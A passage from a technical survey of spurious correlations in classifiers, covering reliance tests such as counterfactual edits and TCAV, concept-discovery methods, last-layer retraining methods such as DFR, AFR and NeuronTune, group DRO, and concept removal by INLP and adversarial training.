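The test that best matches the definition of reliance changes the concept in the input and measures how the output changes. The pronoun swaps in the biographies and Klein's edits with a language model are both tests of this type. They require no minority examples or reference classifier, and they can detect reliance that causes no errors in the test set.

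Kumar and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept can be changed without changing anything else. The label was whether a text consisted of number words, such as "fifteen", or of other words, such as "balloon". The concept was the text's length, which they increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. They defined ΔProb as the change in the predicted probability when the padding is added or deleted, and used it to check the spuriousness score.

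The two measures had a correlation of 0.83 when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random, and 0.95 when they flipped 30%. With no flipped labels, both measures were zero throughout. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The reported p-values imply that each correlation rests on about six points, which gives the correlation of 0.83 a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.06 to 0.98. All the classifiers compared had also gone through the same adversarial training, and real text is much more complicated.

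The measured effect of changing a concept also depends on the scale used. Suppose the change lowers a classifier's score by 1. If the score was 5, the predicted probability falls by 0.01, from 0.993 to 0.982. If it was 0.5, the probability falls by 0.24, from 0.62 to 0.38. A confident classifier can therefore have a small ΔProb even if it gives the concept as much weight as a less confident one. Comparing scores before and after the edit avoids this problem. Averaging signed changes creates another, because increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

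For many concepts, nobody knows what the correct edit would be. In one of the tweet datasets Kumar and colleagues used, annotators had judged each author's gender from a LinkedIn name and photograph. No list of words separates tweets by men from tweets by women, so it is unclear which words to swap. In another dataset, the concept was the author's race, which the dataset's makers had inferred from the author's words and location.

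Some edits change the task feature along with the concept. Deleting "never" from "She never left the house" reverses the sentence's meaning, and the correct label may change with it. If the prediction then changes, the classifier may be using the meaning rather than the presence of a negation word. Rewriting the sentence as "She stayed in the house" removes "never" and keeps the meaning, but it also changes other words. Replacing the background of a bird photograph can leave visible edges around the bird, and the classifier may respond to those.

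An incomplete edit makes a classifier seem to rely on the concept less than it does. For example, swapping the pronouns in a biography leaves the name of a women's college in place, so the test misses a classifier's use of the college to infer gender. A large effect from a careful edit is good evidence that the classifier relies on the concept, especially if edits of similar size that don't change the concept have little effect. A small effect is weaker evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the concept, because the test covers only the part of the concept that the edit changed.

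### Comparing the classifier with a concept direction

When researchers cannot edit the input, they can try to change the concept in the representation instead. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst proceeds as follows:

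1. Collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations at some layer.
3. Take the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the network's zebra score rises as its activations move along v.
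5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

A random direction would give a share of 0.5 by chance. The same procedure can test for social concepts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters to a network's estimate of how likely a photograph is to show a doctor.

Unlike probe accuracy, this calculation involves the network's output. But for a linear main-task classifier with weights w, the rate of increase along v is w · v for every input. The share of inputs with a positive rate is then either 0 or 1, so it doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the concept. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which studies adversarial attacks on such methods, describes a version that preserves the size of the rates by averaging them, then uses a t-test to compare the result with that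 for random images.

The size of the rate can also be misleading, because v has a fixed length regardless of the concept feature's scale. In the earlier example with B = 10, the rate along the concept direction is only 0.03, although the concept contributes a third of a majority example's score. Multiplying the rate by the distance the concept moves the representation would correct this.

More seriously, the concept probe that supplies v may use correlated task features even when the concept can be predicted without them. Suppose a clean classifier has weights w = (1, 0) on the task and concept features, and the probe gives v = (0.28, 0.96). Then w · v = 0.28 for every input, so TCAV gives a share of 1 even though the classifier does not use the concept.

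*Explaining Explainability* (2024) found misleading concept scores in networks trained on images of simple shapes. For the class "striped triangles", only the concepts "stripes" and "triangle" should score highly, and on the unaltered dataset only they did. In an altered dataset, the vectors for different concepts overlapped, and "red" also got a misleadingly high score. Scores for the same concept also differed between layers.

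One remedy is to train the concept vector only on examples with the same task label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as usually necessary when the concept is a confounder. If all the photographs show landbirds, a probe that separates land from water backgrounds is much less likely to rely on the bird. But this requires photographs of landbirds on water backgrounds, which may be scarce.

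*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different sets of random examples give different vectors, and therefore different scores, for the same network and concept. The variance of the measured rates shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The share of inputs with a positive rate may remain unstable however large N is, because an input whose true rate is zero can have a measured rate that is positive or negative. Kim and colleagues had already recommended averaging over several runs.

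*ICON decomposition* (August 2026), a critique of TCAV-type scores, concludes that they remain unstable and, like probes, include the contribution of correlated concepts. They are therefore least reliable when spurious correlations are a concern. For a linear classifier on a fixed representation, a TCAV score adds little to directly comparing the classifier's scores on matched examples that differ in the concept.

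### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

All these tests require someone to already suspect a particular concept. Several other methods instead break the representation into parts, which people inspect to identify those the classifier should not use.

It is easy to test whether a concept bottleneck model uses a concept, because its encoder outputs scores for concepts such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and a simple final layer predicts the label from those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to mark spurious concepts in two such models: PIP-Net, which showed its 100 to 200 concepts as image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, which described its roughly 10 to 30 concepts in words. The datasets were Waterbirds and MetaShift, which contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and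 outdoors.

Deleting the marked concepts was not enough, because the classifier could still get background information from other concepts or be left with too few useful ones. Enouen and Galhotra therefore developed CBDebug, which uses the students' marks to change the training data. It records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts, then trains a second model to distinguish the real pairings of these scores and labels from randomly shuffled ones. It gives more weight to images whose pairing looks shuffled.

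On Waterbirds, if the marked concepts identified the background perfectly, a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 14.7 and a waterbird on water about 0.27. These weights would make background and label independent. CBDebug also pastes or blends unwanted concepts into images that follow the correlation, for instance by adding bamboo to a waterbird on water, and then retrains the model. The effects on worst-group accuracy were as follows:

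| Model and dataset | Original | Marked concepts deleted | Deleted, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Ordinary retraining partly undid the deletion. On Waterbirds, Post-hoc CBM had relied on "beach", "sea" and "forest", and after retraining it relied on "water" and "bamboo". With CBDebug, the top concepts all described birds. Results for Post-hoc CBM varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16 points for CBDebug on Waterbirds. Reweighting without the added images did slightly better than CBDebug there, at 55.6%.

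People did not always agree on which concepts were spurious. Pairs of students who judged the same PIP-Net model agreed 97.9% of the time on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift, but for Post-hoc CBM those rates were 51.4% and 44.8%. When GPT-3.5-turbo replaced the students, it marked more concepts. Deleting these concepts cut Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 2.5%, but CBDebug then raised it to 58.3%. On CelebA, CBDebug with automated marks raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

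This was an easy test of discovery because the students' instructions explained spurious correlations, using wolves and snow as an example, and stated that Enouen and Galhotra had added potentially spurious candidates to Post-hoc CBM's concepts. An unexpected concept, or one with no obvious name, would be harder to spot.

Other methods work on encoders that do not come with a list of concepts. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) decomposed the representations of CLIP, an encoder that places images and text in the same space. They found the main directions of variation, then rotated them so that each image had large values on a few directions and values near zero on the rest. They interpreted each of the resulting 50 concepts from the images and text descriptions that scored highest on it. To remove a concept, they set its value to zero and rebuilt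 the representation from the others.

The test used zero-shot classification, where CLIP picks the class whose text description is most similar to the image. On Waterbirds, removing the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7% and average accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the representation from all 50 concepts gave a worst-group accuracy of only 39.0%, so compression does not explain the gain. Removing the same number of other concepts would also have been a useful comparison.

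The results on CelebA were much weaker. The unwanted concept there was eyeglasses instead of gender, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points. We can't tell from these figures whether CLIP hardly used eyeglasses to judge hair colour or the method failed to isolate them.

Zhao and colleagues also used prior knowledge to choose what to remove. For Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that combined bird types with backgrounds, and marked a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. The decomposition needs no labels, but someone must already suspect the background to do this step. The zero-shot classifier was not trained on Waterbirds, so its reliance on the background came from CLIP's pretraining, not from the 95% correlation in the dataset.

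Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to decompose each representation more finely, into a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise. In 2024, Marks and colleagues used them in a method called SHIFT, which ranks the features by their effect on the classifier's output. A person then reads text that activates each important feature and switches off the features that seem irrelevant to the task.

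"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested SHIFT on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels could not show whether the classifier was meant to predict gender or occupation. Switching off the features that looked gender-related made the classifier more accurate on biographies with balanced genders, and retraining its final layer afterwards improved accuracy further. Because SHIFT ranks features by their effect on the output, it avoids the main weakness of probe accuracy, which can be high even for information the classifier doesn't use. SHIFT can still miss gender information that the autoencoder fails to capture or mixes into a feature that looks relevant to occupation.

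## Benchmark experiments that retrain only the last layer

A network may misclassify waterbirds on land because its encoder represents the bird poorly, or because its final layer puts too much weight on the background even though the encoder represents the bird well. To find out which, researchers retrain only the last layer on held-out data in which label and concept are uncorrelated. If worst-group accuracy then rises sharply, the representation must already have contained a usable task feature.

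### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version of this procedure Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, correlation included. This step needs no concept labels.
2. Discard the final layer and compute the representation of each example in a held-out set that has concept labels, normally the benchmark's validation set.
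3. Keep every example in the smallest group and randomly discard examples from the other groups until all are the same size.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these representations with an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. (Holstege and colleagues whiten the representation before this step.)
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets and average the weights.

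The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the balanced sets are small. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each regression fits 2,048 weights to only 532 images.

The researchers used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for the image benchmarks and BERT for the text ones. In 2022, these results were competitive with the best available:

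| Benchmark | Worst group, original network | Worst group, DFR | Average, original network | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they are likely to drop somewhat when a classifier stops using the correlation.

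Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the encoder had learned the task feature and that the problem was in the final layer. A second test, with no retraining, supports this. They trained a network on Waterbirds images with κ = 0.95 and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained at κ = 1, with no minority examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey did slightly better, at 95.5%. They also found that the scores for a whole image were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is roughly what we would expect if the task and concept features were separate, as many of the proofs assume.

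### What pretraining contributes

These Waterbirds networks all started from ImageNet weights, so they may have had good bird features before training on the benchmark. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by applying DFR to a ResNet-50 that had not been fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. For ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on more images, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The larger pretraining set includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights was not competitive.

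The Waterbirds results show that a final layer can rely on a spurious feature even when the representation encodes the task feature well, but they are weak evidence that a network can learn a good task feature from correlated data. CelebA provides somewhat better evidence, because the best result was 88.3% without fine-tuning and 92.2% with it.

The cleaner evidence comes from small networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained from scratch. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the concept. The bottom half determined the label and showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, which are harder to tell apart. At κ = 1, the networks relied only on the top half and had 0% accuracy in the worst group. A new final layer could still classify the digits and clothes accurately, but not the cars and trucks. At κ = 0.95 and κ = 0.99, the new layer came close to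 the best achievable accuracy on all three. So a network can learn a task feature that its final layer barely uses, if the feature isn't too much harder to learn than the concept or if the training data include a few exceptions to the correlation.

### Why retraining seemed to work on imbalanced data

DFR needs concept labels for its held-out set. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that retraining on held-out data balanced only by class, which requires no concept labels, substantially improved worst-group accuracy, even when the held-out data came from the training set and had the same group imbalance. They left the reason as an open question, which Hill and colleagues tried to answer.

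Their first hypothesis started from neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training examples shrink towards the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so the final layer would learn to separate the majority groups. Held-out examples do not collapse in this way, and they hypothesized that a new final layer fitted to these examples would move towards the max-margin classifier. Under some conditions, that classifier has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

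The experiments supported neither part. To measure collapse, Hill and colleagues compared the spread within classes with the spread between class averages, a ratio that goes to zero as the classes collapse. It did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The ratios for training and held-out data were also within a factor of ten of each other. For the margin part, the new layer converged far too slowly, as described earlier, and a group's smallest margin predicted its test accuracy poorly.

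The margin test is less decisive than the convergence test because it measures the margin as the lowest score among correctly classified examples, without dividing by the length of the weight vector. This measure ignores misclassified examples and grows when all the weights are scaled up, so a low correlation with it does not rule out a role for the geometric margin.

They then tested a simpler explanation, that retraining helps when the held-out data have better group balance than the training data. Within each class, they set the group ratio, the ratio of minority to majority examples, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. They varied it separately for the training and held-out sets while keeping the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they also gave the fully trained networks the held-out examples as training data.

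Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set had the higher group ratio. When it had the lower one, retraining made the worst group worse. A retrained layer also did about as well as a network trained in full at the same ratio. This table gives the correlations from both tests:

| Benchmark | Smallest margin and test accuracy, range over groups | Worst-group accuracy of full training and of retraining, average |
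|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 | 0.74 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.997 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 | 0.80 |

The second column of figures comes from only five group ratios, and one of the CelebA correlations was just 0.35. But the same pattern appeared with a Swin Transformer, a different kind of image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA. It also held at the benchmarks' natural group ratios. Without class balancing, retraining on equally imbalanced data either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of its previous value.

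The way the data were balanced can explain the earlier gains. On CelebA and CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues had also balanced the classes during full training, by drawing examples from the smaller class more often. This lowers worst-group accuracy on those two datasets, so retraining the last layer started from a weak network. On Waterbirds, they retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. Balancing the classes there makes each group 25% of the data, as DFR does.

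### Consequences for margin-based theory

Discarding examples is the only common way to balance groups that changes the max-margin classifier, but the other common methods also change a retrained last layer. Hill and colleagues balanced the classes by weighting, resampling or discarding examples, and each method could bring the retrained layer to about the same accuracy as the best class-balanced training of the full network. The number of examples in each group therefore directly affects the retrained layer, as it affects a classifier under statistical skew or when the task feature only partly predicts the label.

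Some of their results fit the max-margin account better. When they balanced the CelebA groups instead of the classes, discarding examples worked better than weighting or resampling. The group-ratio experiment shows that balance matters, but not which mechanism is responsible. Its result is also compatible with geometric skew, because a smaller minority group is easier to fit with noise.

Training the whole network looks more like the limit that the theorists study. When Hill and colleagues did this with weighted or resampled groups, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply as training continued. Izmailov and colleagues saw similar declines and found that a new final layer largely reversed them. The task feature was still in the representation, but the original final layer had come to rely more on the concept.

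### Class balancing

Class balancing needs no concept labels, but it can also improve group balance. In CelebA, 15% of the training images show blond people. Weighting both classes equally raises that share to 50%, and the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. Men are still only 5.7% of the blond people, so gender still predicts hair colour.

On Waterbirds, class balancing raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% but lowers the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. It has no effect on MultiNLI, whose three classes are already equal in size. Ordinary full training was more robust on MultiNLI than any form of class-balanced retraining that Hill and colleagues tried.

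### Automatic Feature Reweighting

To improve the balance within each class, a method has to guess which examples belong to the minority. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) bases its guess on the original network's errors. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train the network on 80% of the training set and use the other 20% to retrain the final layer. (This is a different Qiu from the one who ran the parity experiments.) Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

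exp(−γ p) / n,

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, n is the number of held-out examples with that label, and γ is a setting of zero or more. A penalty also keeps the new layer close to the old one.

Suppose γ = 4 and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land. The two birds share a label, so n is the same for both. The other factor in the weight is e^(−3.8) = 0.022 for the bird on water and e^(−0.4) = 0.67 for the bird on land, so the bird on land counts 30 times as much. Waterbirds on water outnumber those on land by 19 to 1. If all of them had these probabilities, the land group's share of the waterbird weight would rise from 5% to 61%. At γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes.

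On the real data, γ = 4.4 gave the four Waterbirds groups 15%, 23%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to equal. Hill and colleagues point out that AFR therefore also succeeds by implicitly balancing the groups.

AFR fails to balance the groups on CelebA. It gives more weight to blond men, but also to another poorly classified group about 14 times as large. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the best balancing weights from only the original predictions and the labels, and it could not balance the groups either. Retraining on the same held-out data with weights based on the true groups reached 86% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 82.0% for AFR.

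AFR can also upweight mislabelled examples as if they were minority examples. If a landbird is labelled "waterbird", a good network will give that label a low probability, so AFR will give the image a large weight. The Waterbirds dataset contains some incorrect labels.

AFR uses concept labels to choose γ and the strength of the penalty, but not to fit the new layer. On Waterbirds, AFR got nearly its full gain with about five labelled validation images, while DFR overfitted to the same images and did worse than the original network.

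LaBonte and colleagues took a related approach, choosing held-out examples on which the network disagrees with a version of itself from earlier in training. This approach performed nearly as well as DFR while using no concept labels and less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Both methods rely on errors or disagreements to identify minority examples. This may not work when a network learns the task and the concept together, as happened in the staircase experiments.

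### NeuronTune

NeuronTune uses errors to choose coordinates instead of examples. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, take each class in turn and calculate a score for every coordinate of the representation:

score = median size among misclassified examples − median size among correctly classified examples.

Suppose a coordinate has a median size of 1.8 for misclassified waterbirds and 0.6 for correctly classified ones. Its score is the difference, 1.2, so the coordinate is high mainly when the network misclassifies waterbirds. Since most of those misclassified birds are on land, the coordinate may respond to land backgrounds. NeuronTune sets every coordinate with a positive score to zero and retrains the final layer on class-balanced data. It repeats this process and chooses among the resulting models by summing the absolute values of the scores. Unlike methods that remove a known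 concept before retraining, it needs no concept labels at any stage.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the procedure without setting any coordinates to zero, which leaves only class-balanced retraining. These are the worst-group accuracies, with the AFR results for comparison:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Class-balanced retraining on the training set | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% |
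| NeuronTune | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |

The table omits CivilComments because these papers seem to use two different definitions of its groups. DFR's worst-group accuracy on this dataset is 70.1% in one paper and 81.8% in another.

Class balancing explains about half of NeuronTune's gain on Waterbirds, a small part on CelebA and none on MultiNLI. The rest comes from removing coordinates and depends on the held-out data used to find them. When Zheng and colleagues calculated the coordinate scores from the training set instead of the validation set, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. The balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set probably help too, because they supply many errors on minority groups.

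In another version, they retrained on half of the validation set. With class balancing alone, this gave 73.0% on CelebA, compared with 53.9% from retraining on the training set. A likely explanation is that the encoder has already fitted the training images, including most of the unusual ones, so they no longer show what the final layer gets wrong. Group balance is an unlikely explanation, since blond men are about 0.9% of both sets. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reusing training data worked less well. The conclusion that balance accounts for the improvement applies to retraining on held-out data compared with full training, and does not imply that any balanced data would work.

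The coordinates had to be removed completely. On CelebA, setting them to zero raised the score from 73.0% to 87.3%, but multiplying them by 0.2 gave only 71.5%. The new layer can compensate for a smaller coordinate by giving it a larger weight.

Zheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that NeuronTune brings the weights closer to those of an unbiased classifier. In the proof, the weight on the correlated concept stays the same and the weight on the task feature rises until the two are about equal. Their contributions then roughly cancel on minority examples, so the classifier would go from being mostly wrong on them to guessing. The gains measured in the paper's experiments are much larger, so the theory explains only part of them.

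### When a new last layer is not enough

A new final layer can use only the features the encoder provides. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) argue that an encoder learns the task feature well only if that feature is less noisy than the correlated concept. A feature's noise is the variation in the label that it cannot account for. If annotators often disagree about whether hair is blond but gender is obvious from the photograph, training will favour gender features, and the encoder may learn hair colour too poorly for retraining the last layer to help. They propose freezing some important features first and then training the others. This improved accuracy by 4.5% on two common benchmarks when the features were very noisy.

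Retraining the last layer only partly reduced a network's reliance on texture in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. Their test images had shapes and textures that indicate different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. A standard ImageNet network classified 21.4% of these images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images without their original texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% when only the last layer was retrained and to 60.3% when the whole network was trained on the altered images.

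DFR has also had limited success outside the standard benchmarks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to the spurious correlation.

DFR's equal groups are a good default but not always the best target. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy declined as the group ratio approached 1. They attribute this to a finding in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that the best balance for MultiNLI has more majority than minority examples. This may be because the minority examples are noisier, which is also Hill and colleagues' suggested explanation for why giving those examples extra weight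 during full training harmed the network.

### Balancing during full training

The main alternative to retraining is to correct for the imbalance while the whole network trains. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = the largest, over all groups, of the group's average loss.

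If the four groups have average losses of 0.05, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, the method uses the largest, 0.9, as its loss, and the next step improves the third group. In practice, the method shifts weight towards the worst groups gradually. It needs a concept label for every training example. CelebA has 162,770 training examples, compared with 19,867 in the validation set that DFR uses.

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA, 77.7% on MultiNLI and 69.9% on CivilComments. These figures are close to DFR's, except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was three points better. DFR has a slight advantage in this comparison because it fits its final layer to validation data that group DRO uses only for tuning.

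Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO produces a better encoder. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each network with DFR, the accuracies were 91.1% and 90.0%, respectively. Across all their benchmarks, no specialised training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. The benefit of group DRO was thus mostly in its final layer. Similarly, on CelebA, a network trained without weight decay had a worst-group accuracy about 5 points below the best setting before retraining, but the highest after retraining.

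Another option is to train the whole network on equal-sized groups, as Sagawa and colleagues did with CelebA. In later tests, this reached 89.1% on Waterbirds, 85.6% on CelebA and 68.9% on MultiNLI, below DFR in each case. It probably had too little data. Equal groups leave only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, which may be enough for a final layer but is very little for an encoder. DFR trains the encoder on all the data and uses balanced data only for the final layer.

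### Counterfactual pairs

Group balancing makes label and concept independent across the dataset, while counterfactual data augmentation does this within pairs of examples. A person edits a text just enough to change its label, such as by changing "a gripping horror film" to "a dull horror film", and both versions go into the training set. Both have the same genre, so genre cannot explain why the labels differ. Izmailov and colleagues describe work by Kaushik and colleagues, who made such pairs for sentiment analysis and for the task in MultiNLI. Adding the pairs to the original data reduced reliance on spurious correlations.

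Perfect pairs would solve a problem that group balancing does not. Suppose an example has task value z_m, concept value z_p and label +1, and its edited partner has −z_m, z_p and label −1. Their scores in the direction of the correct label are

w_m · z_m + w_p · z_p and w_m · z_m − w_p · z_p.

When two examples differ only in having opposite values of the concept, any weight on the concept raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so it always reduces the lower of the two. If every example has such a partner, the max-margin classifier puts no weight on the concept. In the dataset with minority points at 2y, making the groups equal in size leaves the weights at (2/3, 1/3), but adding a partner for every point changes them to (1, 0).

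In real pairs, an editor may change other words along with the label, and the task features of the two versions will rarely be exact opposites. Writing the edits also takes much more work than labelling a concept.

### What one labelled concept cannot reveal

In each of the four benchmarks, researchers already know of one concept that is correlated with the label. Balancing the groups removes that correlation but may leave others in place. If a camera watermark agreed with the label in 90% of the images in every Waterbirds group, a classifier that used only the watermark would have a worst-group accuracy of 90%, about the same as AFR.

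High worst-group accuracy also does not rule out some reliance on the background, and researchers would have to change the background to test for it. Kirichenko and colleagues came close to such a test with photographs from nine ImageNet classes. A layer retrained without any correction correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds and 86% on random ones. Retraining on images with random backgrounds improved both figures, though the researchers had again chosen the concept in advance.

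Zheng and colleagues ran a test that did not target a particular correlated concept. They trained a ResNet-18 on the same nine classes and evaluated it on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because they are hard for networks like ResNet-50 to classify. NeuronTune raised accuracy from 24.9% to 37.3%. The gain could come from less reliance on unknown concepts, but the photographs are difficult for many reasons, and nobody has labelled which photographs break a correlation.

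## Experiments that remove the concept from the representation

A retrained last layer may ignore the concept, but the concept is still in the representation, and the next classifier trained on that representation may rely on the concept again. Concept removal changes the representation itself. If no classifier can predict gender from a biography's representation, an occupation classifier cannot use gender either. But when occupation and gender are correlated, occupation features also predict gender, so a method that removes whatever predicts gender will damage those features.

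### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear concept probe on the representation.
2. Scale the probe's weight vector to length 1 and call the result ŵ.
3. Multiply every representation by P = I − ŵŵᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts each point's component along ŵ, so the probe now gives every input the same score.
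4. Train a new probe on the projected representations and repeat until a linear probe does no better than chance.

What INLP removes depends entirely on the direction of the probe, and a max-margin probe can put weight on task features that it doesn't need (Lemma 3.1). Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 2) in (task, concept) coordinates. This is the max-margin solution when minority examples have concept values twice as large as majority examples. The projection then gives

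new task value = 0.8 × task value − 0.4 × concept value

new concept value = −0.4 × task value + 0.2 × concept value.

The point (1, 1) moves to (0.4, −0.2), and (1, −1) moves to (1.2, −0.6). Both points had a task value of 1, so a clean classifier gave them equal scores. Their task values are now 0.4 and 1.2, so the classifier's scores depend on the concept, although its weights have not changed. The classifier can also make new errors. A point at (0.4, 1) was on the correct side of the boundary, but its task value is now −0.08, which puts it on the wrong side.

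Another round of INLP makes the result worse. All the points now lie on one line, and each training point is still on the side of zero that matches its task label. If κ = 0.9, a new probe can use what remains of the task feature to predict the concept with 90% accuracy, so INLP projects again and moves every point to (0, 0).

Kumar and colleagues prove general versions of both results. The first projection damages the task features, and later projections cannot repair them. Each later projection shrinks the representation if its probe finds a new direction, so enough projections can destroy all the information in the representation.

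### Clean classifiers after INLP

To test whether this happens in trained networks, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not rely on the concept. They trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the concept, froze it, and then used INLP to remove the concept from the representation. If INLP removes only concept features, the classifier's accuracy should not change.

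The experiments covered four tasks. The concept was text length in the number-word task and negation in MultiNLI. The other two tasks used tweets. One was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, with the author's gender as the concept, and the other was to classify sentiment, with the author's race as the concept. The encoder was RoBERTa in every task except the number-word task, where it summed fixed word vectors.

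When the probe's training data had κ above 0.5, every MultiNLI classifier fell to chance, and accuracy on the tweets fell below 60%. These three classifiers did not collapse at κ = 0.5, so the collapse was due to the correlation and not simply to the number of projections. On the number-word task, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every κ, though faster at higher values. Balancing the probe's data therefore helps, but enough projections can still damage the classifier.

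One way to avoid a collapse is to stop INLP when main-task accuracy begins to fall. On the number-word task at κ = 0.8, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh projection. By then, adding or deleting the padding words changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started. Stopping there would leave a classifier that relies on the concept more than the original did. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they refitted the main-task classifier after every projection.

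These results undermine amnesic probing, which treats a drop in task accuracy after removal as evidence that the classifier used the concept. Elazar and colleagues' original version used INLP to remove the concept. The clean classifiers did not use the concept, yet their accuracy dropped, so amnesic probing would have given a false positive for each of them.

Removal methods that change the representation less fix part of the problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the procedure with mean projection and LEACE, which remove far fewer directions than INLP. Unlike INLP, both passed control tests of whether the effect comes from losing the concept or just from losing information. Passing these tests does not rule out a false alarm when the concept is correlated with the task, because even a single removed direction can contain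 task information.

### Adversarial removal

In adversarial removal, the encoder, the main-task classifier and the concept probe train together. The probe learns to predict the concept, while the encoder receives the probe's gradient with its sign reversed, which pushes it towards representations on which the probe fails. The hyperparameter λ controls how strong this push is.

The method assumes that a probe will fail only if the concept features are gone. The dataset with minority points at 2y is a counterexample. Suppose the encoder must output a single number. It could output the task value alone, which is y for majority examples and 2y for minority examples. Or it could output the max-margin mixture, two thirds of the task value plus one third of the concept value. The mixture equals y for every training example:

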